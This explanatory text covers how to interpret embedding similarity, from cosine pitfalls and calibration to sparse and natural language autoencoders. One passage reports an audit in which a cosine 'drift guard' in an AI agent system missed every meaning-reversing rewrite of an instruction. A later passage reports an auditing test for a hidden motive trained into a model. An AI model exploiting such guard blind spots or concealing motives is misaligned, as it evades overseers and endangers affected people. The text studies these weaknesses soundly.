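Some decisions rest on a match between two items rather than a score. A bank may link two accounts because their embeddings are close, complaints software may merge two messages as duplicates, or a chatbot may reuse a stored answer because a new question resembles an old one. *GLARE* (2024) describes a similar system that matches legal appeals to the themes of earlier precedents. The reviewer of a match needs to know what the two items have in common and whether that justifies treating them alike.

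### Cosine similarity

The formula for cosine similarity, which most such systems use to compare embeddings, is:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Doubling every number in a vector doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on the vectors' directions.

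Cosine similarity ignores vector length, which can discard a lot of information. In the worked payment example, a large amount on a known device has the vector (2, 0) and a usual amount on a new device has (1, 0). Their cosine is 1, the highest possible, although one payment is unusual only for its amount and the other only for its device. The encoder's first coordinate adds the contributions from amount and device, and the cosine ignores the size of the sum.

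### The same predictions with a different cosine

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) reports a more basic problem. It studies models that use the dot product of a customer vector and an item vector to predict what the customer will choose. Suppose two customers have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The dot product of these vectors is 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine is 0 and the customers look unrelated.

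Now multiply the first coordinate of every customer by 3, and divide the first coordinate of every item by 3. The two changes cancel in every prediction. But the customers are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Stretching the second coordinate instead would make it −0.8. A system that links customers at 0.8 would link these two in one version of the model and not in the others, although all the versions make the same predictions. (Rotating the vectors, as in the first section, would leave the cosine alone.)

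The way training penalises large numbers determines whether it fixes the scale. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties. The first applies to the product of the customer and item matrices and allows any rescaling. In the full-sized version of that model, one permitted scale gives every item a cosine of 0 with every other item. The second applies to each matrix separately and produces unique cosines, though whether those are the most meaningful ones remains an open question. Earlier work they cite found that the first penalty gave better predictions on new data. A company that picks its model on accuracy alone may therefore choose the one whose cosines are arbitrary.

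The proofs cover only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse. Cain found some evidence of this in the digit-recognition network described earlier. Changing the coordinates left every prediction the same, yet moved the cosine between two cases by 0.13 on average. It also replaced roughly two of each case's ten nearest neighbours. (Cain puts the change at 28%, which is the share of the two combined lists that does not appear on both.)

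Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that training is at fault, not the cosine. If training forces every vector to have length 1, a coordinate can't normally be stretched without breaking that rule. Bouhsine concedes that rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help.

The argument should hold for most real data, but the proof's conclusion is slightly too strong. In the example above, the two customers' vectors are as long as each other both before and after the stretch. Shrinking them to length 1 in each version, and adjusting the items to match, gives two models that both satisfy the rule and make the same predictions, but with cosines of 0 and 0.8. Adding a third customer at (1, 0) removes this exception, and a bank with thousands of varied customers is unlikely to encounter it. It is therefore useful to ask a supplier whether the encoder's training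 used vectors of length 1 or someone added the cosine later.

Even with a settled scale, cosine similarity suits some text encoders better than others. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared nineteen similarity measures on nineteen encoders. On the ten encoders that spread their variance over many directions, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the correct labels by only 0.001 on average. On the other nine, where a few directions dominate, the improvement was 0.055. The best alternative for those nine usually compared the rank order of the coordinates, which limits the influence of a few very large values.

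A reviewer can check for this by calculating the most variable coordinate's share of the total variance. Parupudi sets the threshold at 1%, which suits text encoders with hundreds or thousands of coordinates but not small transaction embeddings. In CARTA's vectors of 16 numbers, the largest share is at least 6.25%, even when the variance is spread equally.

### What a cosine of 0.8 means

Engineers often choose a round number such as 0.8 as the cosine similarity threshold for a match. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, tested that threshold on six widely used text encoders, using 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. At a cosine threshold of 0.8, one encoder matched 17.5% of the pairs and another matched 84.5%.

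The encoders were much closer on the order of the pairs, and their rank correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.81 to 0.86. Their cosine values differ because training crowds the vectors into a narrow part of the space. Even unrelated sentences therefore get a high cosine, and how high depends on the encoder. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 with one encoder and 0.19 with another.

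Calibration corrects the values without touching the embeddings. For each encoder, Tacheny fitted an increasing curve that converts a cosine *s* into the average rating people give to pairs with that cosine. The simplest is S-shaped:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

The fitting procedure sets *a* and *b* to match the ratings of 5,749 other pairs. Two more flexible curves gave nearly the same results. Tacheny grouped test pairs with similar scores and compared the scores with the human ratings. The average difference was 0.04 to 0.36 for raw cosines, depending on the encoder, and 0.01 to 0.04 after calibration. Calibration changed decisions just as much, as these four encoders show.

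| Encoder | Pairs accepted at a raw cosine of 0.8 | Share of those that people rated at least 0.8 | Same share at a calibrated score of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

A company that replaces its encoder and keeps its old threshold can therefore change its decisions drastically without noticing. Calibrated scores are relevant only if the ratings used for calibration are relevant to the decision. When Tacheny applied the same curves to two datasets whose annotators had followed different instructions, the scores were off by 0.06 to 0.14, and for all-mpnet-base-v2 their error was larger than the raw cosine's. A bank that merges complaints should calibrate against its own staff's judgments of whether two complaints concern the same incident, because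 general ratings of sentence similarity measure something else. It should also check how high the calibrated scores go. With the S-shaped curve, no test pair reached 0.9, so a threshold set at 0.9 for caution would have accepted none of them.

Calibrating with an increasing curve can't correct a wrong ranking, because a pair with a higher cosine always gets a calibrated score at least as high as a pair with a lower one. Tacheny found that two encoders disagreed about which of two pairs was more similar in 8.0% to 14.8% of cases, depending on the encoders, and calibration can't settle those disagreements. Calibration also applies the same correction to every kind of item. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that cosines from the language model BERT understate the similarity of common words, compared with human judgment. A curve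 that raised the scores of common words enough to correct this would also raise those of rare words with the same cosine.

### "Withhold" and "administer"

The ranking errors that matter most involve pairs of texts with almost the same words and opposite meanings. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, August 2026) audited a "drift guard", a check in a working AI agent system meant to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The guard raised an alarm when the cosine similarity between the old and new text fell below 0.60.

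Frias gave the guard 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and it caught none. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients reporting chest tightness, and scored 0.9608. None of the 56 scored below 0.83, which was still far above the level that would trigger the alarm. A better threshold would not have solved the problem, because fifteen faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, in the same range as the broken ones. Even the best thresholds Frias could find, chosen on the test data, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.57 on one of the two sets of texts and 0.55 on the other. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5.) The guard was worst at ranking texts when a rewrite weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity. Either change could occur in a rewrite of a bank's payment rules.

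Off-the-shelf tools have the same weakness. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, includes a filter that treats documents as redundant and removes them at a cosine similarity of 0.95. In Frias's tests, the filter dropped without warning the document that disagreed with the other one 20% to 90% of the time, depending on the encoder. A complaints team could lose the message in which a customer withdraws an earlier admission this way.

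### Separating wording from meaning

A simple test of reversals can mislead, because people usually reverse an instruction by changing one word but paraphrase it by changing most of its words. Frias measured word overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full paraphrases about 0.06. A test built from such pairs can't show whether the encoder responds to meaning or to wording.

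Frias therefore wrote four variants of each original text to vary meaning and wording separately. An invented example from payments starts with the instruction "Release the payment if the customer confirms it."

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Release the payment once the customer confirms it." | "Let the money go through after the account holder says yes." |
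| Opposite decision | "Block the payment if the customer confirms it." | "Stop the money going out after the account holder says yes." |

The naive test compares the bottom-left cell with the top-right one, while the matched test compares the rows within each column. Frias ran both on nine encoder configurations and two tasks, and measured how often a pair with the same decision scored higher than a pair with opposite decisions (the AUROC). On the naive test, the AUROC was 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations. On the matched test, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The encoders had seemed to rank meaning backwards mainly because of how the pairs differed in wording.

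The two strongest configurations did even better on close reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap, scoring 0.79 to 0.90. Some embeddings therefore do distinguish reversals from paraphrases, but the configuration in the audited system performed at chance on the matched test. Even the strong configurations are hard to use with one fixed threshold, because the best thresholds for closely worded pairs and distant pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56.

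This helps explain why the obvious repairs failed. Replacing the guard's encoder with the one that did best in the audit gave a balanced accuracy of 0.43 on separately written texts. Adding word overlap as a second input gave 0.75 on the first set of texts but 0.53 on the separate set, where faithful rewrites varied much more in wording. A team that tested this repair only on its own examples would have put it into use. The AUROC of a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another fell from 0.83 to 0.53.

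Frias worked alone, and the matched test has only ten pairs per cell for each task. One person labelled the pairs, and one language model generated all the texts, which are short software and clinical instructions. The separate set came from an isolated session rather than an independent writer, and no other team has repeated the work. It is hard to doubt that the guard failed, because every score was far from the alarm threshold. The ranking of the encoders is much less certain, so a bank shouldn't use it to choose one.

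Other research supports the general finding. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) cites several independent studies in which text similarity models handled negation poorly. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that match images to text, five of them retrained to handle negation or sentence structure better. For a query such as "no umbrella", an image without an umbrella should outscore an image with one, but it did so only 9% to 19% of the time. When the researchers instead used the basic model to estimate the probability *p* that the object was present, and ranked images by 1 − *p*, the figure rose to 89%.

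The same division of labour would help an investigator who wants past fraud cases that did *not* involve a new device. The embedding can find similar cases, and an ordinary filter on the device field can exclude those that involved a new device.

### "This case resembles earlier fraud"

An alert that shows a similar past case is easy to understand and gives the analyst something to look up, but it can also make a weak match look convincing. Suppose the stopped payment from the worked example, with the vector (3, 2), turned out to be fraud. The large payment on a known device and the usual payment on a new device each have a cosine similarity of 0.83 with it. At a threshold of 0.8, both count as resembling earlier fraud, although the model gives them fraud probabilities of only 0.27 and 0.12.

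The result also depends on which cases the software searches. If it searches only confirmed frauds, it will find a nearest fraud for every payment, even an ordinary one. A fairer search covers all past payments and reports how many of the nearest ones were fraudulent. If 3 of the nearest 50 were, the local fraud rate is 6%. That may be sixty times the overall rate, but 94% of the most similar payments were still legitimate, which an analyst who sees only the three frauds can't know. The alert should also distinguish frauds that an investigator confirmed from payments that an earlier model only flagged.

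An explanation based on similarity is faithful only if the similarity contributed to the decision. If the system blocked the payment because it was close to a known fraud, the neighbour is part of the procedure "actually applied", to use the CJEU's phrase. If a decision head calculated a risk score and the software looked up a neighbour afterwards, the resemblance played no part in the decision. Cain's experiment shows that the neighbours can change while every prediction stays the same. A bank can still show an analyst a neighbour found this way as background, but shouldn't give it to the customer as the reason.

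### Which parts of two items match

To say *in what respect* two items are alike, an analyst has to divide the similarity among their parts. Ordinary attributions credit one input at a time, but a similarity score comes from multiplying two embeddings, so a word in one text counts only in combination with the other text. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, therefore credit *pairs* of inputs, one from each item. They extend integrated gradients to two inputs:

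Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) × (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ × (bⱼ − rⱼ)

Here *a* and *b* are the two items and *r* is the reference. Jₐ is an *integrated Jacobian*, a table of how strongly each input moves each coordinate of the embedding, averaged along the line from *r* to *a*. J_b is the same for *b*. If *r*'s embedding is zero, the values of A add up exactly to the dot product of the two items' embeddings.

The payment model meets that condition, because a usual amount on a known device has the vector (0, 0). The earlier fraud, (3, 2), and the large payment on a known device, (2, 0), have a dot product of 6. The method attributes (2, 1) of the fraud's vector to its large amount and (1, 1) to its new device. The other payment's vector comes entirely from its large amount. Multiplying the two amount parts gives 4, and multiplying the fraud's device part by the other payment's amount part gives 2. A third of the match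 therefore comes from comparing one payment's device with the other's amount, which a fraud analyst would not count as a resemblance. This happens because the encoder adds the effects of a large amount and a new device together in its first coordinate.

With text, the method produces a grid of word pairs. In one example from Möller and colleagues, the model correctly related "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. But a screen that highlights only the strongest pairs can mislead. The top 5% of pairs made up 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, so for many sentences their share was far higher or lower. The standard deviation fell below 5 points only when at least 78% of the pairs were included.

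The exact version also requires changes to the model. The team had to shift the embeddings so that the reference became zero, replace the cosine with a dot product and retrain. For the best model, this lowered the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.876 to 0.859 when similarity was measured by cosine. Explanations from the adjusted model apply to a company's decisions only if the company uses that model to make them. Opitz and colleagues describe an approximate version that works on existing models. It needs two backward passes through the network for every coordinate of the embedding, or 1,536 passes for a typical text encoder with 768 coordinates, which is practical for a disputed case but not for every match.

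Opitz and colleagues also cover methods that make similarity easier to read from the start. Some train separate parts of the embedding to represent aspects such as quantity or negation. For "two men are singing" and "three men are singing", such a model can report that the concepts raise the similarity and the numbers lower it. Others match the texts word by word, using a vector for each word. This gives a clear picture, but by the last layer each word's vector has absorbed information from its neighbours, so a line connecting two words may really reflect something elsewhere in the sentence. Opitz and colleagues regard no method as guaranteed to be faithful, and recommend treating each as a separate piece of evidence. (Sparse autoencoders offer another route, describing a retrieval result by the learned features that the query and document share.)

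*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) describes a method for explaining the distance between two embedded items without access to the model's internals. The method keeps one item fixed and makes many copies of the other with random parts hidden. It embeds the copies and ranks them by cosine distance to the fixed item. It then attributes the match to the parts that tend to be visible in the closest copies and hidden in the most distant ones. When Meijer and Bos compared a photograph of a bee with one of a fly, the wings made the embeddings more similar and the stripes made them less similar.

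Random masks make the result vary from run to run. The standard deviation of each pixel's value between runs was about 0.14 with 100 masks and about 0.03 with 2,000. A reviewer should therefore run the method twice with different random seeds before relying on a detail. Meijer and Bos produced explanations only for images. To use the method on payments, a bank would have to decide what "hiding" a merchant or a past transaction means, the same choice of reference that affects Shapley values.

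### Maps of embeddings

Vendors and analysts often display embeddings as a map, with coloured clusters and a dot for each customer or transaction. Two common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, place the dots so that close neighbours in the full space stay close on the page. They can't preserve everything else when they reduce 256 coordinates to two.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that adding the same constant to every squared distance between points leaves a t-SNE map unchanged. Suppose squared distances are 1 within two groups of customers and 4 between them, so customers in different groups are twice as far apart as customers in the same group. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the distances themselves about 10.05 and 10.20. The groups now barely differ, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same map with the same clear gap. An analyst therefore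 can't use the gap to judge how distinct the groups are.

Outliers matter especially to fraud teams, and a t-SNE map can hide them. Bergam and colleagues prove that such a map can't place one point extremely far from all the others, however unusual it is. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside an ordinary cluster, so a new type of fraud could look like normal business. In some high-dimensional data, adding a single point in the middle destroyed the visible clusters.

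*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that published analyses commonly interpreted the distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve them. A map is still a reasonable way to find cases worth examining, but anyone claiming that two groups are separate or that a case is an outlier should first check the distances in the original embedding.

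Interactive maps may help with some questions. *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) compared a static t-SNE map with an interactive tool that generates new examples between existing points and shows how the classifier labels them. The 16 computer scientists in the study, who worked with simple images of digits and clothes, reasoned better about what would change a label when they used the interactive tool, though the static map sometimes showed the boundaries more clearly. The tool generates its examples with a second model, so the picture only approximates the classifier's behaviour.

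### An audit with matched pairs

A company can use Frias's design to test its matching system on its own records. The procedure below adapts that design for a reviewer who can get scores from the system but may not be a programmer.

1. Write down what counts as a match for this decision. For duplicate complaints, it might be the same customer, the same incident and the same request.
2. Choose about 60 real cases as originals, covering the common types and the ones where a mistake would be costly.
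3. Write four variants of each, as in the table above. Include reversals, changed amounts, changed deadlines and "must" weakened to "may". For transactions, change one decisive field, such as the device, and separately change several fields that shouldn't matter.
4. Measure the word overlap and adjust the variants until, within each column, it is about the same for both rows. Do this before looking at any similarity score, so that the scores can't influence the wording.
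5. Ask two people who know the field to label every pair without seeing its score, and discard the pairs they can't agree on.
6. Run the pairs through the live system, recording the encoder version, the similarity measure and the threshold.
7. Calculate the AUROC for each column separately, and count the errors at the live threshold.
8. Repeat the test with pairs written by someone who didn't build the system or write the first set.

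A test with 60 originals is enough to expose a serious failure but not to prove that the system is safe. Even if the system separates all 60 close reversals from their originals, its true error rate could still be about 5%.

If the AUROC for closely worded pairs is near 0.5, the score can't separate reversals from paraphrases, and calibration won't help. The company can still use the system to suggest candidates if a person or a check of the actual fields makes the decision. If the AUROC is high in both columns but the best thresholds are far apart, a single cut-off will fail on one kind of pair, so those matches also need a second check. If one threshold works well in both columns and on the second writer's pairs, the company can calibrate the score on fresh examples and consider letting the system act alone where mistakes are easy to reverse. If the company changes the encoder, it needs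 to run the whole test again.

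## Describing the contents of a representation in words

A matched-pair audit can show that a similarity score is unreliable, but not in what respect two items are alike. A probe can show this only if somebody already suspects the answer and has labels for it. Two other methods start from the vector and produce words. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the vector as a short list of labelled features, and a *natural language autoencoder* turns it into a few paragraphs of text. The words from either method can be wrong even when the mathematics behind them works well.

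### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns from a large collection of existing vectors, while the model that produced them stays unchanged. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the vector has coordinates, and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them. For a vector *x*, it computes

z = TopK(W(x − b) + c)  
x̂ = Dz + b

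*W* and *c* give every feature a score for how strongly it is present. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest, and any negative scores, to zero. The remaining nonzero scores are the features' *activations*. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, *b* is a common starting point, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts *W*, *c*, *D* and *b* to minimise the reconstruction loss, |x − x̂|², averaged over the collection. Some versions replace the limit *k* with a penalty on the sum of the activations. Without any such restriction, the network could copy the vector, and its features would be no easier to read than the original coordinates.

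Two directions, (1, 0) and (0.83, 0.55), are enough of a dictionary for the payment model from the first section, with one active feature at a time. The usual payment on a new device is 1 times the first direction, the large payment on a known device is 2 times the first, and the stopped payment, (3, 2), is 3.61 times the second. The reconstruction is perfect. Rotating all the vectors makes coordinates useless as reasons, but it doesn't cause the same problem for features, because the dictionary can rotate with the vectors and leave the activations unchanged. Stretching the vectors can still change the best dictionary, because it changes how much each error counts.

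The features have no names at this point. To label one, engineers usually collect the items that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. In the payment example, a large amount on a known device activates the first feature most strongly, so that description is the natural label. But a usual amount on a new device also activates the feature, at half the strength. The label is therefore wrong for one of the two payments that activate the feature, and this error can't be detected from the reconstruction loss, which is zero.

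### One search result, feature by feature

*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) applies the method to medical search at the health-technology company Doctolib. The text encoder produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the sparse autoencoder describes each vector with at most 64 of 3,072 features. The system ranks passages by the cosine similarity between the query's feature list and each passage's. Once both lists are scaled to length 1, a feature's contribution to the score is its activation in the query multiplied by its activation in the passage.

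One query was about how kidney stones affect quality of life. The first-ranked passage answers it. The sixth-ranked passage is about a different disease and mentions kidney stones only for a small subgroup of patients. These four features separate the two passages most.

| Feature label | Activation in query | Contribution, first place | Contribution, sixth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.184 |
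| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.244 | 0.171 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.031 | 0 |

Together they make up about three-quarters of each passage's score. The breakdown is easy to follow except for the last row, whose label refers to a pandemic although neither the query nor the winning passage mentions one. Perhaps the feature responds to how something affects people's lives, and the examples used to label it happened to concern a pandemic. The contribution of 0.031 is correct whatever the feature means, but a reviewer who trusted the label would wrongly report that the query and the passage both concern a pandemic.

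A second query shows how the method can help an engineer diagnose an error. The query was about the laboratory monitoring needed by newborns on retinoids (a class of skin drugs). A passage about acne patients ranked fourth, while the passage with the answer ranked twenty-third. The acne passage had high activations for "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", but zero for "infant health". The correct passage recommends blood-lipid and liver tests every three months, yet its activation for "laboratory" is zero, apparently because it never uses the word.

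Doctolib's breakdown explains the ranking exactly because the system ranks by these features. Most systems compare the original embeddings, so a feature list made afterwards may describe something that didn't affect the score. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this harder case. One of its examples pairs a query on Karl Marx's account of profit with a passage on surplus value. An ordinary sparse autoencoder found two shared features, labelled roughly as economic theory and detailed explanations, but these labels would fit thousands of passages.

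The paper's own method adds three small networks that use the passage's embedding to predict the embeddings of a summary, a statement of purpose, and a set of questions and answers. It then looks for features that the query shares with the original embedding or any of the three predicted ones. For the Marx passage, it found "capitalist employment and wage labor", "surplus value and capitalist profit" and "prices, wages, and income distribution". This is a much better description, but the last two features were inactive in the original embedding, the only one the retriever had compared with the query.

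Cai and colleagues therefore tested whether the shared features mattered to the original score. They removed the features' directions from the passage's embedding and recalculated the similarity. The similarity fell on all seven datasets, and the average drop was larger than when they removed an equal number of the ordinary autoencoder's shared features. This is evidence that the features together raised the score, but not that surplus value did so individually. A reviewer who wants to cite one feature needs to test it by removing that feature alone.

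### How much of the vector survives

A short list of features can't reproduce a vector exactly. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) rebuilt vectors from a search encoder called SimLM using their features, and measured how much they differed from the originals. They then ran searches with the rebuilt vectors and scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first result is always relevant and 0.5 if the first relevant result is always second. They also gave a language model nine passages that strongly activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out, which random guessing would do 10% of the time.

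| Active features | Variance not rebuilt | Search score | Odd one out found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 0 | 0.411 | – |
| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 16.4% | 0.338 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 76.4% |

Allowing more features preserves more of the vector but makes each feature less coherent. Even with 128 features, the search score is 10% lower than with the original vector, so the missing part contains some information useful for search.

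Extra training can hide this loss. When Bouchacourt and Brison trained only for reconstruction, with 64 active features, search quality on their training collection fell 5.2 points from about 53 on a 100-point scale (NDCG@10, which rewards ranking the most relevant passages highest among the first ten). It did not fall with 256 features. Adding a second training objective that pulls queries toward their relevant passages raised the 64-feature version's score to 57.1, above the original embedding's. But on MIRIAD, a medical collection not used in training, that version scored 68.8, compared with 77.2 for the original embedding. An explanation built from the retrained features therefore describes only the new system.

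Cai and colleagues also report that adding the three predicted vectors to the comparison improved search, raising the average NDCG@10 from 61.5 to 64.2 for the main encoder in their study. That gain is useful for a search engine, but it does not measure how well the sparse features rebuild the embedding. Their method had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary autoencoder at every limit they tried, from 16 to 512 active features.

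Results can be better still when the autoencoder works on the separate vector for each token, before the encoder merges them into one. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) fed such features to BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, and matched or beat the original retrievers' cosine scores. A company that has stored only one vector per customer or complaint would have to run the encoder again to use this method.

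### Labels beyond the strongest examples

Bouchacourt and Brison tested their labels by giving a language model a label and a new text, and asking how likely the feature was to be active. The AUROC was 0.74 on the training collection and 0.62 to 0.68 on five others, where 0.5 is chance. Five medical experts did far better, with their combined answers correct for 27 of 30 passages. However, the features in the experts' test came from the 60 with the best scores, out of more than 2,000, so the result shows the quality of the best labels rather than typical ones.

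How well a label fits also depends on how strongly the feature is active. On the training collection, the language model's average estimate was 0.46 when the feature was among a text's five strongest, 0.23 for ranks 16 to 20, 0.13 for ranks 46 to 64, and 0.06 for inactive features. Bouchacourt and Brison read the decline as a sign that the labels track strength. That is fair, but the decline also means that the label of a feature near the bottom of the list is only slightly more informative than no label.

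A better procedure includes weakly activating examples from the start. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) wrote each label from documents across the whole range of activation. They then had a language model use the label to sort 50 documents by how strongly they would activate the feature, and kept only features whose predicted and actual order had a correlation above 0.7. But when they informally checked a sample of labels by turning them into exact search patterns, only about half matched the feature's behaviour, and the rest were too broad.

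An incomplete label can pass every test if the test data never separate two conditions. Suppose a payment feature is active only for new devices used at night, and all the new devices in the test data appear at night. The label "new device" will fit the test data perfectly but fail when a customer uses a new phone at noon.

A label also applies only to the dictionary it was written for, and retraining can produce a different one. If the payment model's limit is two active features instead of one, the dictionary above still works, but so does one with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). One describes the stopped payment with a single feature and the other with two. Both rebuild every payment perfectly, so their reconstruction loss is the same, and the starting values of the training run may determine which one it produces. Clavié and colleagues trained each autoencoder five times and averaged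 the search results. This is good practice for measuring search quality, but stable search quality doesn't show that each run learned the same features. A company that wants to cite a feature should train several dictionaries and check whether a feature with similar activations appears in most of them.

### Sparse features or a simple probe?

If a lender wants to know whether its embeddings encode sex, an ordinary probe with proper controls is cheaper than a classifier built on sparse features and probably just as accurate. Dugan and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which such classifiers performed only as well as linear probes on the raw activations. Their own results look more favourable to sparse features. They built detectors of AI-written text from Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, and measured their AUROC on text from the training source and on two outside collections.

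| Detector | Training source | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma, not readable | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Counts of grammar and punctuation | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Labelled features of fine-tuned Gemma | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Labelled features of original Gemma | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

The last row's classifier outperforms the opaque detector on both outside collections, using only features that passed the label test. This is a strong result for readable classifiers, but the main comparison doesn't include a simple probe on original Gemma's raw activations, so the advantage could come from using the original model, which had not adapted to one dataset, rather than from the sparse features. Only the third row's classifier explains the opaque detector, and it shares that detector's poor performance on the COLING test set.

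The better argument for sparse features is that they reveal patterns nobody thought to probe for. On a set of academic peer reviews, every AI-text detector the team trained was almost perfect, so they suspected a shortcut. The feature list showed several. A feature for double colons after bold headings was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and in 11 by people. A probe could reach the same accuracy without anyone learning about the headings. Someone accused of using AI can also respond to a claim about their headings, which they can't do with a score.

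The team tested whether such features affected the result by having a language model rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time. The correlation between a feature's stated importance and the effect of removing it was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 for general text. If an employer used a detector like this on application letters, the correlation would be closer to the range for general text.

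### From a vector to a paragraph and back

A feature list can express only what is in its dictionary. In May 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method without this limit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the language model under study. One receives an activation, here meaning the whole vector inside the model at one token, and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the writer for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction:

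variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

Both copies first learn from summaries written by another Claude model, which brings the variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The final descriptions don't seem to rely on a hidden code, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly.

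A description that scores in that range can still leave out what matters to a decision. Across the four payments in the worked example, the first coordinate accounts for 62.5% of the variance. A description that preserved this coordinate exactly, and gave only the average value of 0.5 for the second, would score 0.625. For the stopped payment, the decision head would give the rebuilt vector a fraud probability of 0.73 instead of 0.98, and the system would let the payment through.

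Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a rhyme on "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words. They then rebuilt a vector from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model ended on "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. When they replaced the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited text, the model's behaviour didn't change. The description had captured something the model used, but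 not precisely enough for the rebuilt vector to replace the original activation.

### Invented details

The descriptions often contain *confabulations*, specific claims that are false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example from the rhyme test, where a description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" although nothing like it appeared in the text. In another case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a specific chronicle that wasn't in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so better reconstruction doesn't make the details more accurate.

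Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are right more often than names, quotations and other specifics, and that claims repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. All these findings concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check. There is no similar evidence on the accuracy of claims about what the model inferred or intended, and no reason to assume they are more reliable.

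The method has nonetheless produced useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so the team looked for and found training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. In a separate test, AI agents had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Agents that had the descriptions but not the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for agents using other tools.

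### Passing the test without the vector

A description can be accurate and still reveal nothing about the vector if the writer could have produced it from the input alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier methods, LIT and Patchscopes, on questions such as which currency a country uses. Each method used a language model's activations to answer the question. For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the original text instead of the activations. With Llama 3, LIT and the text-only version both averaged 64% correct, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral, the text-only version averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

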